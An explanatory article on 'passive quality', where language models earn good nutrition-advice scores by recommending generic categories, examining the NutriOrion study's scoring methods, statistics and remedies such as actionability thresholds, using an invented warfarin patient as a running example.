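# Passive Quality: When Language Models Score Well by Giving Generic Healthy Advice

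## What is passive quality?

Passive quality is a problem in grading advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It occurs when a model earns a good quality score by recommending broad, safe categories, such as "more vegetables" or "lean protein", instead of things a person could buy, cook or do. The term comes from nutrition research, but the problem can occur wherever people ask a model what to do and someone else grades the answer.

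### One patient, two answers

Ruth, an invented patient, is 68. She has high blood pressure, takes warfarin (a drug that slows blood clotting) and eats a can of soup for lunch every day. Doctors want patients like her to limit sodium, a component of salt. The sample soup label in New York City's *Using Food Labels to Eat Less Sodium* lists 950 mg of sodium per cup and two cups per can, so a lunch like Ruth's would contain 1,900 mg. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) gives a daily limit of 2,300 mg and an ideal of 1,500 mg.

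Ruth asks two chatbots what she should change. One tells her to eat more vegetables and less salt. The other tells her to replace the canned soup, starting Monday, with two cups of a lower-sodium lentil soup whose label lists no more than 350 mg of sodium per cup. It also tells her to heat a sliced carrot in the soup.

The second answer would bring Ruth's lunch down from 1,900 mg of sodium to 700 mg at most. The consumer publication Nutrition Action lists several brands of soup with 350 mg or less per cup, compared with 800 to 900 mg for a typical canned soup. The answer includes a carrot because Ruth takes warfarin, which works against vitamin K. According to the NIH Office of Dietary Supplements' *Vitamin K*, sudden changes in how much of the vitamin a patient eats can strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. A medium carrot has 8 micrograms of vitamin K, compared with 145 in a cup of raw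 spinach.

A rater who judges only whether each answer is healthy would pass both. Eating vegetables and cutting down on salt are healthy, so the rater has no reason to mark the first answer down. A strict rater might even score the second answer lower, because 700 mg is still nearly half of the ideal daily limit. Nobody can raise that objection to the first answer, because it contains no number. But only the second answer tells Ruth what to buy at the shop. She could also follow the advice to eat more vegetables by having a bowl of spinach every day, and the rater would never find out.

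### Where the term comes from

The term "passive quality" comes from *NutriOrion* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, February 2026), a paper about a group of cooperating language-model agents that plans diets for stroke patients. Wu and colleagues plotted how healthy each system's recommended foods were against how often the system named a specific food. Some systems scored high on healthiness but low on naming specific foods. They called this a form of "Passive Quality", in which systems scored well by "recommending generic healthy categories rather than specific meals".

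The term appears only in that passage of the paper, and Wu and colleagues left it out of a separate abstract summarising the same system. One group coined it in passing, and it is not yet an established term.

Put generally, passive quality is a good score on a quality measure that a model reaches by recommending generic good categories instead of specific items. A generic recommendation names only a category or a principle, such as "healthy foods". A specific one names an identifiable item or act, such as "grilled salmon". Both halves of the definition matter. Vague advice that scores badly is just bad advice, and vague advice that nobody scores is just vague. Passive quality depends on the measure as well as the answer, so "eat less salt" can show it when the rater asks about health and stop showing it when the rater asks what Ruth should buy. Nor does the term imply that a model is trying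 to please its graders. (A close relative, passive safety, is a low count of safety violations that arises because the advice names too little to violate anything.)

Generic advice also has defenders. In the British Dietetic Association's *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice?*, a dietitian compared weight-loss advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI. Both recommended balanced meals, whole foods and a calorie deficit. The dietitian found ChatGPT's answer "a bit surface-level" but liked Google's as "a good generic starting point". That is a fair way to judge an answer when the system doesn't know the person's medical history. Generic advice is harder to excuse in Ruth's case, because the model could have used the details about the soup and the warfarin.

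A good score is therefore hard to interpret, because it can mean that the advice was good or only that it contained nothing to fault.

### Four properties of advice

Words like "good" and "helpful" cover several qualities, and advice can have some of them without the others. Advice is correct if following it would do the person good and no harm. It is specific if it names an identifiable item or act. It is actionable if the person could carry it out as given, which means it must be specific and usually must also give an amount, a time and a method. It is personalised to the extent that it depends on the facts of the person who receives it. Each of the following four pieces of advice for Ruth is missing something.

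| Advice | Correct | Specific | Actionable | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat less salt." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Eat grilled salmon." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "From tomorrow, stir a cup of baby spinach into your soup at lunch every day." | Not for Ruth | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Because you take warfarin, keep your vitamin K intake steady." | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The salmon recommendation is the easiest of these to misjudge. Ruth knows which food to buy but not how much of it, how often to eat it, or which meal it should replace. Wu and colleagues use "grilled salmon" as an example of a specific recommendation, and it would get full credit under their metric, the Actionability Rate. The rate is 1 minus the share of recommendations that are generic, so strictly speaking it measures specificity.

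The spinach suggestion is close to real advice from Nutrition Action, which suggests adding some to soup as it heats, partly for the potassium. That is sensible for most readers, but it would give Ruth a sudden daily dose of vitamin K. She could still eat spinach. *Patient Education on Oral Anticoagulation* advises that patients on warfarin can eat such foods as long as their habits stay consistent from week to week, and doctors adjust the warfarin dose according to regular blood tests. The problem would be starting suddenly without telling anyone. The same sentence could be correct for Ruth's neighbour and wrong for Ruth, so a rater who has not seen the patient's details cannot always judge correctness either.

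The advice about vitamin K has the opposite fault. It accounts for the one fact about Ruth that the others ignore, but it doesn't tell her which foods contain the vitamin.

### How researchers score advice

A quality score measures how good the recommended content is. The passage on passive quality uses Food Compass 2.0, which rates the healthfulness of foods from 0 to 100. Wu and colleagues averaged these ratings over the foods in each plan. Other quality scores come from experts who read and grade the whole answer.

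Experts often grade on a scale of 1 to 5, where 1 means "strongly disagree" with a statement and 5 means "strongly agree". The score therefore depends heavily on the statement. The survey that Wu and colleagues gave to dietitians has one item on whether the diet is balanced across food groups and another on whether the instructions are specific and actionable, with details such as portions and frequency. "More vegetables and less salt" might earn a 4 on balance and a 1 on the instructions. Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, 96% of the AI's answers reached the threshold of 4 for quality, so the scores do little to distinguish useful answers from empty ones.

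With a yes/no rubric, the grader marks each criterion on a list as met or not met. *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012) explains that people agree more easily on a sharp two-way choice than on fine gradations, which makes such rubrics attractive. But some criteria only require that a problem be absent. The same dietitians' survey, for example, includes a yes/no question about whether a plan avoids introducing any conflict with the patient's drugs or diseases. Ruth's generic answer gets a "yes" because it names no food that could conflict with anything. A rubric will catch passive quality only if at least one criterion requires something to be present, such as a named food or an amount.

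Dietitians' time is expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. These judges do well on clear criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well models write software specifications, two people checked answers against 852 yes/no criteria. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of them, and a single LLM judgment agreed with a person on 89.9%. That result may not carry over to looser questions about diet, such as whether advice is good for Ruth, which takes a lot of context to judge. Although its pooled figures hid the difference, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models and people agreed most where the task had objective cues, and only weakly where a grader had to score a single answer without further context.

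A preference model predicts which of two answers to the same question is better, usually after learning from many choices people have made between such pairs. Developers use preference models to train language models as well as to grade them, so whatever those people liked can influence how later models write. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), dietitians who chose between pairs of answers valued exact foods and nutrients, but also a balanced and encouraging tone. A generic answer can have that tone without naming any exact foods.

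None of these scores is worth much if two graders would give the same answer different marks. The simplest check is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but two people guessing at random would agree some of the time too. Cohen's kappa (κ) takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two dietitians sort 100 recommendations into specific and generic, and they agree on 90. If each calls 50 generic, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.80. If each calls only 10 generic, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.44. Cohen, who devised the statistic, would have called that "moderate". McHugh considers that label too generous for health research and regards anything below 0.60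 as inadequate.

Even a high kappa shows only that the raters agree with each other. Two dietitians who judge only whether Ruth's advice is healthy will both pass "more vegetables" every time.

Correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they move together in a perfectly straight line. McHugh warns that it can be a poor guide to agreement. A rater who always marks one point lower than a colleague has a correlation of 1 with that colleague but never gives the same mark. Correlation helps when comparing two different measures, for instance to see whether the models with better quality scores are also the ones that name specific foods. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. An r of 0.6 gives a share of 36%, so a model can still score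 well on quality and hardly ever name a food.

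## What did the nutrition study that named passive quality find?

In the NutriOrion study, some systems scored well on quality while rarely naming a specific food. Dietitians gave 6 points out of 8 to an agent built on Qwen 72B, a freely downloadable language model, although four in five of its recommendations were generic. Wu and colleagues called this a "fluency trap". Other systems named specific foods even less often but came within a few points of the best system on a food-healthfulness score. Wu and colleagues called this a "Conservative Trap" and introduced the term passive quality to explain it, but their explanations of both results are less convincing than the scores.

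### The patients and the systems

The 330 patients were stroke survivors who had taken part in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey. Each patient's record lists what they ate in 24 hours, their laboratory results and their medication. The systems wrote diet plans from these records, but no patient received one. The study therefore measured how graders rated the advice, but not whether anyone could follow it or became healthier. The paper reports dietary improvements, including 167% more fibre, but that figure comes from a calculation that replaces the foods patients had eaten with the foods NutriOrion recommended.

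It isn't clear where all 330 patients came from. The paper gives the survey years as 2011–2012, but only 229 people in that cycle said a doctor had told them they'd had a stroke, according to the CDC, the US public health agency that runs the survey. An undated abstract by Wu and colleagues, with a different title but the same number of patients and the same headline scores, dates the survey data to 2019–2021. The mismatch doesn't obviously favor any system, but it would make the patient group hard for another team to rebuild. Wu and colleagues posted the full paper on 20 February 2026, and co-author Darren Liu lists it on a CV as in review.

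NutriOrion is a team of ten agents that all run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. If it received Ruth's record, separate agents would first examine her body measurements, test results, medication and diet, without access to one another's conclusions. One would flag her high blood pressure, and another would look up warfarin in a database of drug labels. Specialist dietitian agents would then revise the diet assessment based on these findings, for example by applying the sodium limits of DASH, a diet designed to lower blood pressure.

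Medical conditions can call for opposite diets. DASH includes a lot of potassium, for instance, while patients with kidney disease may have to restrict it. To settle such conflicts, another agent ranks the patient's problems by a weighted sum:

Priority = (w₁ × severity) + (w₂ × urgency) + (w₃ × modifiability)

Each of the three properties gets a value from 0 to 1, and the weights (w) determine how much each one counts. Modifiability is how much a change of diet could improve the problem. A final agent writes the plan, starting with the highest-ranked problems. It is instructed to avoid foods that conflict with the patient's drugs. Each recommendation has an action ("continue", "replace" or "add"), a food and a reason. One of Ruth's might be to replace the lentil soup because of its sodium.

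The researchers compared NutriOrion with 12 other systems. Six used Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B, with each model set up as a ReAct, chain-of-thought and Self-Refine system. The ReAct agents alternated between reasoning and looking things up. The chain-of-thought systems followed a fixed series of steps without returning to earlier ones, and the Self-Refine systems wrote a draft, criticised it and rewrote it. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 only as ReAct agents.

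The remaining four ran on GPT-4o mini, like NutriOrion. Two were versions of NutriOrion with a part removed. The other two were a "round table", in which a physician, a dietitian and a pharmacist agent discussed the patient freely, and an "ensemble", in which three agents with different temperaments voted on what to recommend. All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models give generic advice.

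### How the dietitians scored the plans

Two registered dietitians graded the plans without knowing which system had written them. They used NCP-QUEST, a tool for checking the quality of the notes that dietitians write about their patients. In the study's version, a plan earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four items, for a maximum of 8:

- **Diagnosis:** the plan identifies the patient's most urgent nutritional problem.
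- **Intervention:** it prescribes appropriate actions in standard terms.
- **Link:** the actions follow from the diagnosis.
- **Specificity:** it names specific foods instead of categories.

The two dietitians agreed closely, with a κ of 0.82, above McHugh's minimum of 0.60. But specificity makes up only a quarter of the score, so a plan that names no food can still earn 6 points.

Scores also depend heavily on format. To get full marks for the intervention, a plan must use standard terms such as "continue", "replace" and "add", the three actions built into NutriOrion's plans. The researchers asked all 12 competitors for the same format, so none was excluded, but eight systems failed to produce it and automatically got zero on every item except diagnosis. The format requirement matters because the people who designed the winning system also designed the comparison. Concealing the systems'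 names was a sensible precaution, but the plans still looked different, with NutriOrion's averaging 2,663 characters and those of the leading commercial models 17,925.

The second score was the Actionability Rate, or 1 minus the share of generic recommendations. The dietitians labelled each recommendation as specific or generic.

Suppose a system gives Ruth ten recommendations. Seven name a food: lower-sodium lentil soup, a carrot, grilled salmon, porridge, an apple, unsalted almonds and plain yogurt. The other three are "more vegetables", "lean protein" and "healthy snacks". The rate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, or 70%.

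Replacing "healthy snacks" with either "a pear" or "salted crisps" would raise the rate to 80%, because the rate doesn't depend on whether a food is good for Ruth. It also doesn't account for portion sizes, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

The κ of 0.82 applies to the expert scores. The paper gives no separate figure for how well the dietitians agreed on which recommendations were generic.

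### The "fluency trap"

NutriOrion came first on both scores. The first five systems in the table followed the required format and the other eight did not.

| System | Expert score (out of 8) | Specificity item (out of 2) | Actionability Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutriOrion | 7.5 | 1.5 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 91.2% |
| Qwen, ReAct | 6.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
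| Llama, ReAct | 4.5 | 0.5 | 18.1% |
| NutriOrion without specialist roles | 2.0 | 0 | 85.6% |
| Llama, Self-Refine | 1.5 | 0 | 43.4% |
| Qwen, Self-Refine | 1.0 | 0 | 32.9% |
| Llama, chain of thought | 1.0 | 0 | 26.4% |
| Round table | 1.0 | 0 | 19.5% |
| Qwen, chain of thought | 1.0 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Ensemble | 0 | 0 | 37.6% |
| NutriOrion without its fixed workflow | 0 | 0 | 24.2% |

Only about one in 45 of NutriOrion's recommendations was generic, compared with one in 11 for GPT-4.1 and Claude. But NutriOrion beat Claude by only half a point on the expert score, the smallest possible gap, since every score in the table is a multiple of 0.5. One extra point from one dietitian might account for it. The paper doesn't report how many plans the dietitians graded for each system, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the difference.

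Surprisingly, the Qwen ReAct agent finished only half a point behind GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 was specific more than four times as often. Wu and colleagues call this a "fluency trap" because the agent reasons fluently enough to earn a respectable score, and the score doesn't show how rarely it names a food.

Fluency may be part of the explanation, but the researchers did not measure it, and the marks seem to have a simpler explanation. The Qwen agent and GPT-4.1 earned the same marks on diagnosis, intervention and the link between them, 5 points out of 6. They differed only on specificity, where GPT-4.1 got 1.5 and Qwen got 1. A plan that only partly meets a criterion gets 1 point, so an agent can be generic four times out of five and still get half the marks for specificity.

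The dietitians may have been right to give the Qwen agent those 5 points. A plan that correctly put Ruth's blood pressure first and advised less salt for that reason would deserve credit, even if it left her to work out what to have for lunch. But it would be a mistake to treat the plan's total score as a measure of how useful it would be to her.

### Does good advice have to be specific?

Across the 13 systems, the expert score and the Actionability Rate had a correlation of 0.63. Wu and colleagues take this to confirm that specificity is "a necessary but insufficient condition for quality". The figure is correct, as anyone can check from the table, but it cannot support that conclusion.

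With only 13 systems, the correlation of 0.63 is an imprecise estimate. Its square implies that the two scores share about 40% of their variation, but the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.88, so the true relationship could be anything from weak to very strong. Even this range is too narrow, because the usual formula treats the systems as independent, and they share only five underlying language models.

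The expert score also contains a specificity item, so the researchers were partly comparing specificity with itself. Removing that item lowers the correlation only slightly, to 0.61.

The zeros given for wrong formatting are a bigger problem. When the researchers removed NutriOrion's specialist roles, it still named specific foods in 85.6% of its recommendations but scored zero for specificity because its plans were in the wrong format. The low totals of the bottom eight systems are therefore very little evidence on whether specific advice is better. Among the five systems that followed the format, the correlation is higher, at 0.86, but with only five cases it would have to reach about 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

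A single good generic plan would disprove the claim that specificity is necessary for quality. The two can be highly correlated even when there are such exceptions, so a correlation would not prove the claim, even with more data.

The Qwen agent looks like an exception if 6 out of 8 counts as good. If a good plan needs more than 6, the claim is true, but only because of how the points add up. The other three items are worth 6 points in total, so any plan that scores higher must earn something for specificity.

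A better test would be to take one set of plans, replace the named foods with categories, change nothing else, and have dietitians grade both versions. The difference in scores would show how much the graders cared about specificity. The other half of the claim, that specificity is not enough, is much easier to accept, because a plan that recommended ten brands of salted crisps would be unhealthy but have an Actionability Rate of 100%.

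### The chart behind "passive quality"

The chart uses Food Compass scores instead of the dietitians' grades. It shows each system as a bubble, with its average score on the vertical axis and its Actionability Rate on the horizontal axis. The bubble is larger if the system recommended a wider variety of foods.

NutriOrion and GPT-4.1 are at the top right, with food scores of about 80 and high actionability. The Llama ReAct agent and the round table are at the top left, with food scores of about 75 to 78 but actionability below 30%. Wu and colleagues call this corner the "Conservative Trap" and accuse the systems in it of passive quality. Most of the chain-of-thought systems are at the bottom left, which they call the "Failure Zone", with food scores below 50 and few specific foods.

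The generic systems at the top left scored nearly as well as the specific ones. Someone who chose a system by its food score alone would still pick NutriOrion or GPT-4.1, but they might think the choice mattered little, because the gap is only 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. The scores would not show them that one system names a food nine times out of ten and the other only one time in five.

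Wu and colleagues name two systems as examples of passive quality, and neither did especially well with the dietitians. The Llama agent got 4.5 out of 8 and the round table got 1, although the round table lost most of its marks because of its format. The paper's example of the fluency trap is the Qwen agent, which it does not name when discussing the Conservative Trap. Generic advice can therefore score well on one measure and poorly on another, so developers have to check each quality score separately to know whether a system has this problem.

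The chain-of-thought systems don't fit well with the paper's explanation that the systems at the top left scored high because their advice was generic. Their own advice was about as generic, with actionability of 7.8% and 26.4%, but most of their results were at least 25 points worse. Generic advice doesn't guarantee a good food score, so something else must have separated the two groups.

One possible explanation is that the score reflects only the foods that the systems named. The food score is an average over items that the researchers could match to a food database, and a phrase like "eat healthily" is hard to match to anything. If the Llama agent made five recommendations and only one was a food, such as grilled salmon, its good score might have come entirely from the salmon, and the four generic recommendations would not have affected it. Each bubble in the chart combines all of a system's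 plans, so the chart doesn't show whether this happened.

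## How can an average quality score hide generic advice?

An average food score can hide generic advice if it covers only the foods a plan names, as may have happened in the NutriOrion study. It can also hide such advice if a phrase such as "more vegetables" gets the good score of the whole category. Wu and colleagues don't say how they scored generic phrases, and their paper contains hints of both methods.

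### From a phrase to a score

Wu and colleagues first matched the recommended foods to codes in the Food and Nutrient Database for Dietary Studies (FNDDS). The US Department of Agriculture uses this database to calculate the nutrients in what people report eating in NHANES, the survey that also supplied the study's patients. *2021-2023 Food and Nutrient Database for Dietary Studies Documentation* (Rhodes, Morton and colleagues, 2024) lists 5,432 foods and drinks. Each has an eight-digit code, and the first digit usually identifies one of nine food groups.

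The matching method came from DietAI24, a system that estimates the nutrients in a photographed meal. DietAI24 relies on standard codes for both foods and portions, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*. That works for a photographed meal, which always contains food in some amount, but a sentence of advice may mention neither a food nor an amount.

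The researchers then looked up each code in Food Compass 2.0, a rating system from Tufts University. In *Food Compass 2.0 is an improved nutrient profiling system to characterize healthfulness* (2024), Barrett, Shi and colleagues used it to score 9,273 foods and drinks. The scale runs from 1 to 100, although Wu and colleagues give it as 0 to 100. A score of 70 or more means people should eat more of the food, and a score of 30 or less means they should eat as little of it as possible.

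According to Tufts University's website, Food Compass scores a food on 54 attributes in nine domains, such as vitamins, additives and processing, all measured per 100 kcal. A beneficial attribute earns up to 10 points, a harmful one loses up to 10, and a ratio, such as unsaturated to saturated fat, can do either. Each domain's score is the average of its attribute scores, or their sum for food ingredients. The total combines the domain scores and is rescaled to run from 1 to 100. According to *Validation of Food Compass with a healthy diet, cardiometabolic health, and mortality*, which used an earlier version, the domains for specific fats, for fibre and protein, and for plant chemicals each count for only half.

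Nutritious, lightly processed foods score well. Blueberries score 100, while white rice scores 23 and a cola-flavoured soft drink scores 1.

Finally, Wu and colleagues took two averages:

Plan score = total score of the plan's matched foods / number of matched foods

System score = total of the plan scores / number of plans

In the second average, a plan with one matched food counts as much as a plan with ten.

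### When the category gets the score

FNDDS has codes for unspecified foods, marked "NS" (not specified) or "NFS" (not further specified), because survey participants can't always remember what kind of milk or fish they had. Rhodes and colleagues base the nutrient values for these entries on sources such as consumption surveys and food supply statistics. For example, the values for unspecified chocolate milk used to be based entirely on fat-free milk, but in the 2021–2023 edition they are based on a mixture of 25% fat-free and 75% low-fat.

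This is a sensible way to handle a gap in someone's memory, because the person did drink some kind of chocolate milk and a typical mixture is a good guess at what it was. But when a plan includes the advice to eat more vegetables, Ruth hasn't chosen a vegetable yet. The code would give the plan credit for a typical one, whatever she went on to buy.

A generic food code can score higher than a specific vegetable. Food Benchmark's *Foods Database*, an unofficial website, lists Food Compass scores for individual food codes. Its figures seem close to the published ones. It puts 61.8% of vegetables above 70, and Barrett and colleagues put 63% at 70 or above. The website gives "Raw vegetable, NFS" (not further specified) 100, the highest possible score, and gives raw beets and plain cooked carrots 91.

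Suppose one plan tells Ruth to eat more raw vegetables and more fish, while another recommends cooked carrots and baked catfish. The website gives both baked catfish and unspecified fish cooked with butter a score of 83. If the software picked these entries, the generic plan would average 91.5 and the specific one 87. The generic plan would score 4.5 points higher even though its Actionability Rate would be 0% and the specific plan's would be 100%.

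Choosing a different code could reverse that result. "More vegetables" might match mixed vegetables cooked in oil, which score 81, or canned mixed vegetables, which score 67. The same phrase could therefore score anywhere from 67 to 100, a much wider range than the 2 to 5 points separating the best systems in the NutriOrion chart from the ones that Wu and colleagues criticized for passive quality.

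Some phrases, such as "healthy foods" and "more protein", have no natural match because each covers several of the database's food groups. Software might force a match, for instance by treating "more protein" as protein powder, or it might leave the phrase out.

### When the phrase drops out

Leaving generic phrases out of the average can also produce a good score. Suppose a plan for Ruth makes ten recommendations. Two are baked catfish and cooked carrots, and the other eight are phrases like "eat healthily". If only the two foods count, the plan scores (83 + 91) / 2 = 87.

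Suppose a second plan replaces the eight phrases with eight foods that average 78. Its score is (83 + 91 + 8 × 78) / 10 = 79.8. That is 7 points lower than the first plan's score, although the second plan gives Ruth five times as many things to buy and the average for the eight added foods is in the range that Food Compass encourages.

This is a form of missing-item bias. The average of the available items is a fair estimate for the whole plan only if the missing items would have scored about the same. That may not be true of diet advice, because a model's plan might list salmon for dinner, where a healthy choice is easy, but only "healthy snacks" where Ruth needs more help.

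The usual remedies for missing data don't work well here, because a phrase like "healthy snacks" doesn't name a specific food that has a score. The plan's true average depends on which foods Ruth chooses. The first plan would average 97.4 if she chose a food with a score of 100 for each of the eight generic phrases, but 18.2 if she chose cola every time. Counting each phrase as zero would also be unfair, because it would rate "more vegetables" below cola.

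Whole plans can drop out too, because a plan with no matched foods has no average. Wu and colleagues' check for conflicts between food and drugs suggests how often this might happen. Among 157 patients on certain drugs, they counted the plans that contained at least one actionable food. The two systems they criticize for passive quality, the Llama ReAct agent and the round table, had 97 and 114 such plans. If the food scores covered only named foods, they might have left out 38% of these patients for the Llama ReAct agent and 27% for the round table. But NutriOrion had only 132 such plans, although nearly all its recommendations were specific, so some plans may be missing for another reason, such as a failed run.

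The paper's explanation of passive quality implies that generic categories received their own scores, but its appendix suggests that some did not. In the appendix, Wu and colleagues compare patients' test results with the nutrients in their recommended foods, using the same code matches as the food score. They warn that some of the generic systems named too few foods to give reliable correlations, which would be surprising if every generic phrase had received a code.

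The correlations also look like a result of small samples. The Llama chain-of-thought system had a correlation of 0.81 between patients' blood glucose and the sugar in their recommended foods, and the Llama Self-Refine system had one of −0.84 between body mass index and calories. NutriOrion's correlations were much weaker, from −0.19 to −0.35. Extreme correlations are common when there is little data. With only two patients who differ on both measures, the correlation is always 1 or −1.

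Small samples could also explain the poor food scores of most chain-of-thought systems, since an average of only a few foods can be very high or very low. If healthy categories had received their usual scores, these systems should have done about as well as the other generic ones. The evidence therefore favours the view that many generic phrases dropped out of the average. If so, Wu and colleagues were right that a good food score can accompany generic advice but wrong about the reason, because the scores would have come from the few foods the systems named.

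Specific foods can also go unscored. Rhodes and colleagues describe a complete update of the soup codes for the 2021–2023 edition, while Barrett and colleagues' scores cover foods reported up to 2018. Software that used the newer codes might match Ruth's lentil soup correctly but find no score for it.

### What a food average leaves out

Even if every phrase matched perfectly, the average would not depend on how much of each food the plan recommended. White rice scores 23 whether Ruth eats a spoonful or a whole pot. Researchers who rate a person's whole diet get round this by giving more weight to foods that supply more energy. *Compatibility of the food compass with dietary indices and sustainable eating behaviors* gives the formula:

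Diet score = sum of (food score × energy from that food) / total energy

Suppose Ruth eats 200 kcal of white rice, which scores 23, and 40 kcal of blueberries, which score 100. The plain average of the two scores is 61.5. The energy-weighted average is (23 × 200 + 100 × 40) / 240, or about 36, because most of the energy comes from the rice.

Wu and colleagues took a plain average over foods. The database, FNDDS, has a default portion for people who can't remember how much they ate, but Rhodes and colleagues warn against treating it as the average amount, so it could not simply have been used to fill in the missing portions.

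The difference matters because the best evidence for Food Compass comes from energy-weighted scores. Barrett and colleagues calculated these scores for 47,099 US adults, who averaged 36.6. After adjustment for other factors, the fifth of people with the highest scores had a 24% lower risk of death than the fifth with the lowest. This supports Food Compass as a measure of what people eat, but it doesn't show that a plain average of recommended foods predicts anyone's health. NutriOrion's score of about 80 is also not directly comparable with the adults' average of 36.6.

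An average of food scores can also miss gaps in the diet. A plan of ten different vegetables might average over 90 despite containing no grains, dairy or protein foods. The Healthy Eating Index would be more likely to reveal these gaps, because it rates a set of foods together against the US dietary guidelines. *Healthy Eating Index and Bone in Obesity* (Sukumar and Alsayed, 2026) describes the index's 13 components. Nine reward eating enough of something, such as whole grains or seafood, and four reward limiting something, such as sodium or added sugars. The total score ranges from 0 to 100.

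In Barrett and colleagues' survey data, the energy-weighted Food Compass score and the 2015 version of the index had a correlation of 0.78, so real diets that score well on one usually score well on the other. But the index requires amounts, which many plans don't give. It also wouldn't reliably detect generic advice, because "Eat two cups of vegetables a day" could earn credit without naming a vegetable.

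Another limitation is a ceiling effect. Most foods in several healthy groups score 70 or more, including 89% of nuts, 82% of seafood and 80% of legumes. A system that stays within these groups will probably score well, leaving little room for a better system to score higher.

The ceiling can hide differences that matter to a patient. Food Compass gives 100 to both regular and reduced-sodium canned green beans cooked without fat. Australia's Health Star Rating gives the regular beans 4 stars and the reduced-sodium beans 4.5. Ruth, who needs to cut down on salt, should choose the reduced-sodium can, but a plan would gain no Food Compass points for specifying it.

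### How a weighted score can reward the wrong system

Researchers can include actionability in the final score, but it won't make much difference if it has little weight. Take two illustrative systems, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. System A has a quality score of 0.78 and an Actionability Rate of 0.18. System B has a quality score of 0.60 and an Actionability Rate of 0.90. If quality gets 90% of the weight, their scores are:

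A = (0.9 × 0.78) + (0.1 × 0.18) = 0.72

B = (0.9 × 0.60) + (0.1 × 0.90) = 0.63

A scores higher, even though more than four in five of its recommendations are generic. With these weights, one point of quality offsets nine points of actionability. B's large lead on actionability adds only 0.07 to its score, while A's much smaller lead on quality adds 0.16.

The geometric mean treats a weakness more harshly. For two measures, it is the square root of their product:

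A = √(0.78 × 0.18) = 0.37

B = √(0.60 × 0.90) = 0.73

B now scores much higher. But the geometric mean above changes the weights as well as the formula, because it weights the two measures equally. The table separates these two effects.

| Rule | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, 90% quality | 0.72 | 0.63 | A |
| Weighted average, 50% quality | 0.48 | 0.75 | B |
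| Geometric mean, 90% quality | 0.67 | 0.62 | A |
| Geometric mean, 50% quality | 0.37 | 0.73 | B |
| Quality score, if actionability is at least 0.50 | Excluded | 0.60 | B |

In this example, the weights matter more than the type of mean. With an ordinary weighted average, A wins whenever quality gets more than 80% of the weight. A geometric mean raises that threshold only to about 86%. Researchers who switch to a geometric mean but still weight quality heavily may therefore get the same winner.

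The same trade-off can occur inside a quality score. In the NutriOrion study, good marks for diagnosis and intervention could offset a plan's generic advice. Food Compass also adds up strengths and weaknesses. On Food Benchmark's list, Buffalo sauce scores 84, one point more than baked catfish. But it gets the worst grade from Nutri-Score, a European food label, and wouldn't help Ruth cut down on salt.

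### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to publish quality and actionability scores separately, as Wu and colleagues did. But separate scores may not produce a winner. A's recommendations are healthier and B's are more specific, so a company that sells A can advertise its quality score and leave out its actionability score.

Separate scores also don't help if the quality score is based on very few foods, so researchers need to state how many items they scored, for instance "87, based on 2 of 10 recommendations". This takes little extra work, since they already count the matched foods to calculate the average. They would have to decide what counts as one recommendation, because "eat more vegetables, fruit and fish" could be one or three. They should also count generic phrases separately from specific foods that had no score.

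Multiplying the quality score by the share of items scored gives exactly the same result as counting every generic phrase as zero, so it has the same problem with cola. In Ruth's first plan, both methods would turn 87 into 17.4.

A minimum threshold stops a good quality score from making up for very generic advice. If systems need an Actionability Rate of at least 50%, system A fails, however healthy its recommendations are. But the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a patient would hardly notice the difference between a system that fails at 49% and one that passes at 51%. In a plan with ten recommendations, a dietitian who relabels one of them changes the rate by 10 percentage points. Developers also have less reason to improve a system once it has passed.

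The geometric mean avoids a sudden cut-off and rewards improvement at every level, but it is harder to explain and becomes unstable near zero. With equal weights, raising actionability from 2% to 4% increases the total score by 41%, even though the advice is still almost entirely generic. The result also depends on where a scale begins. An expert rating of 1 out of 5 becomes 0.20 if researchers divide it by 5, but if they rescale the ratings so that the worst one is zero, it becomes 0 and so does the total score.

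Despite these problems, there are good reasons to use a single score. A clinic that can afford only one system has to choose between A and B, and developers often need one score to decide which version to keep. Barrett and colleagues note that governments and companies use food ratings for labels, marketing restrictions and purchasing. The ratings also help shoppers, few of whom would want to compare 54 attributes of every soup.

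Even with two published scores, anyone who chooses between A and B must still weight them by deciding how much quality to give up for more specific advice. A published formula at least lets other people see that decision and disagree with it.

For diet plans like Ruth's, where the system has the patient's details and is supposed to recommend what to eat, a reasonable compromise is to set a minimum actionability score and rank the systems that meet it by quality. Researchers should also publish both scores and the number of items they are based on. B would win under this rule, and the clinic could still see that B's recommendations scored 0.18 lower than A's for quality.

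## Do other studies find good quality scores beside poor actionability?

Chatbots in health studies often get high marks for quality or clarity but low marks for actionability, sometimes 0%. Other studies using the same scoring tool have reported actionability above 80%. Differences in the questions the studies asked and the way they counted seem to explain much of the gap.

### How researchers score patient information

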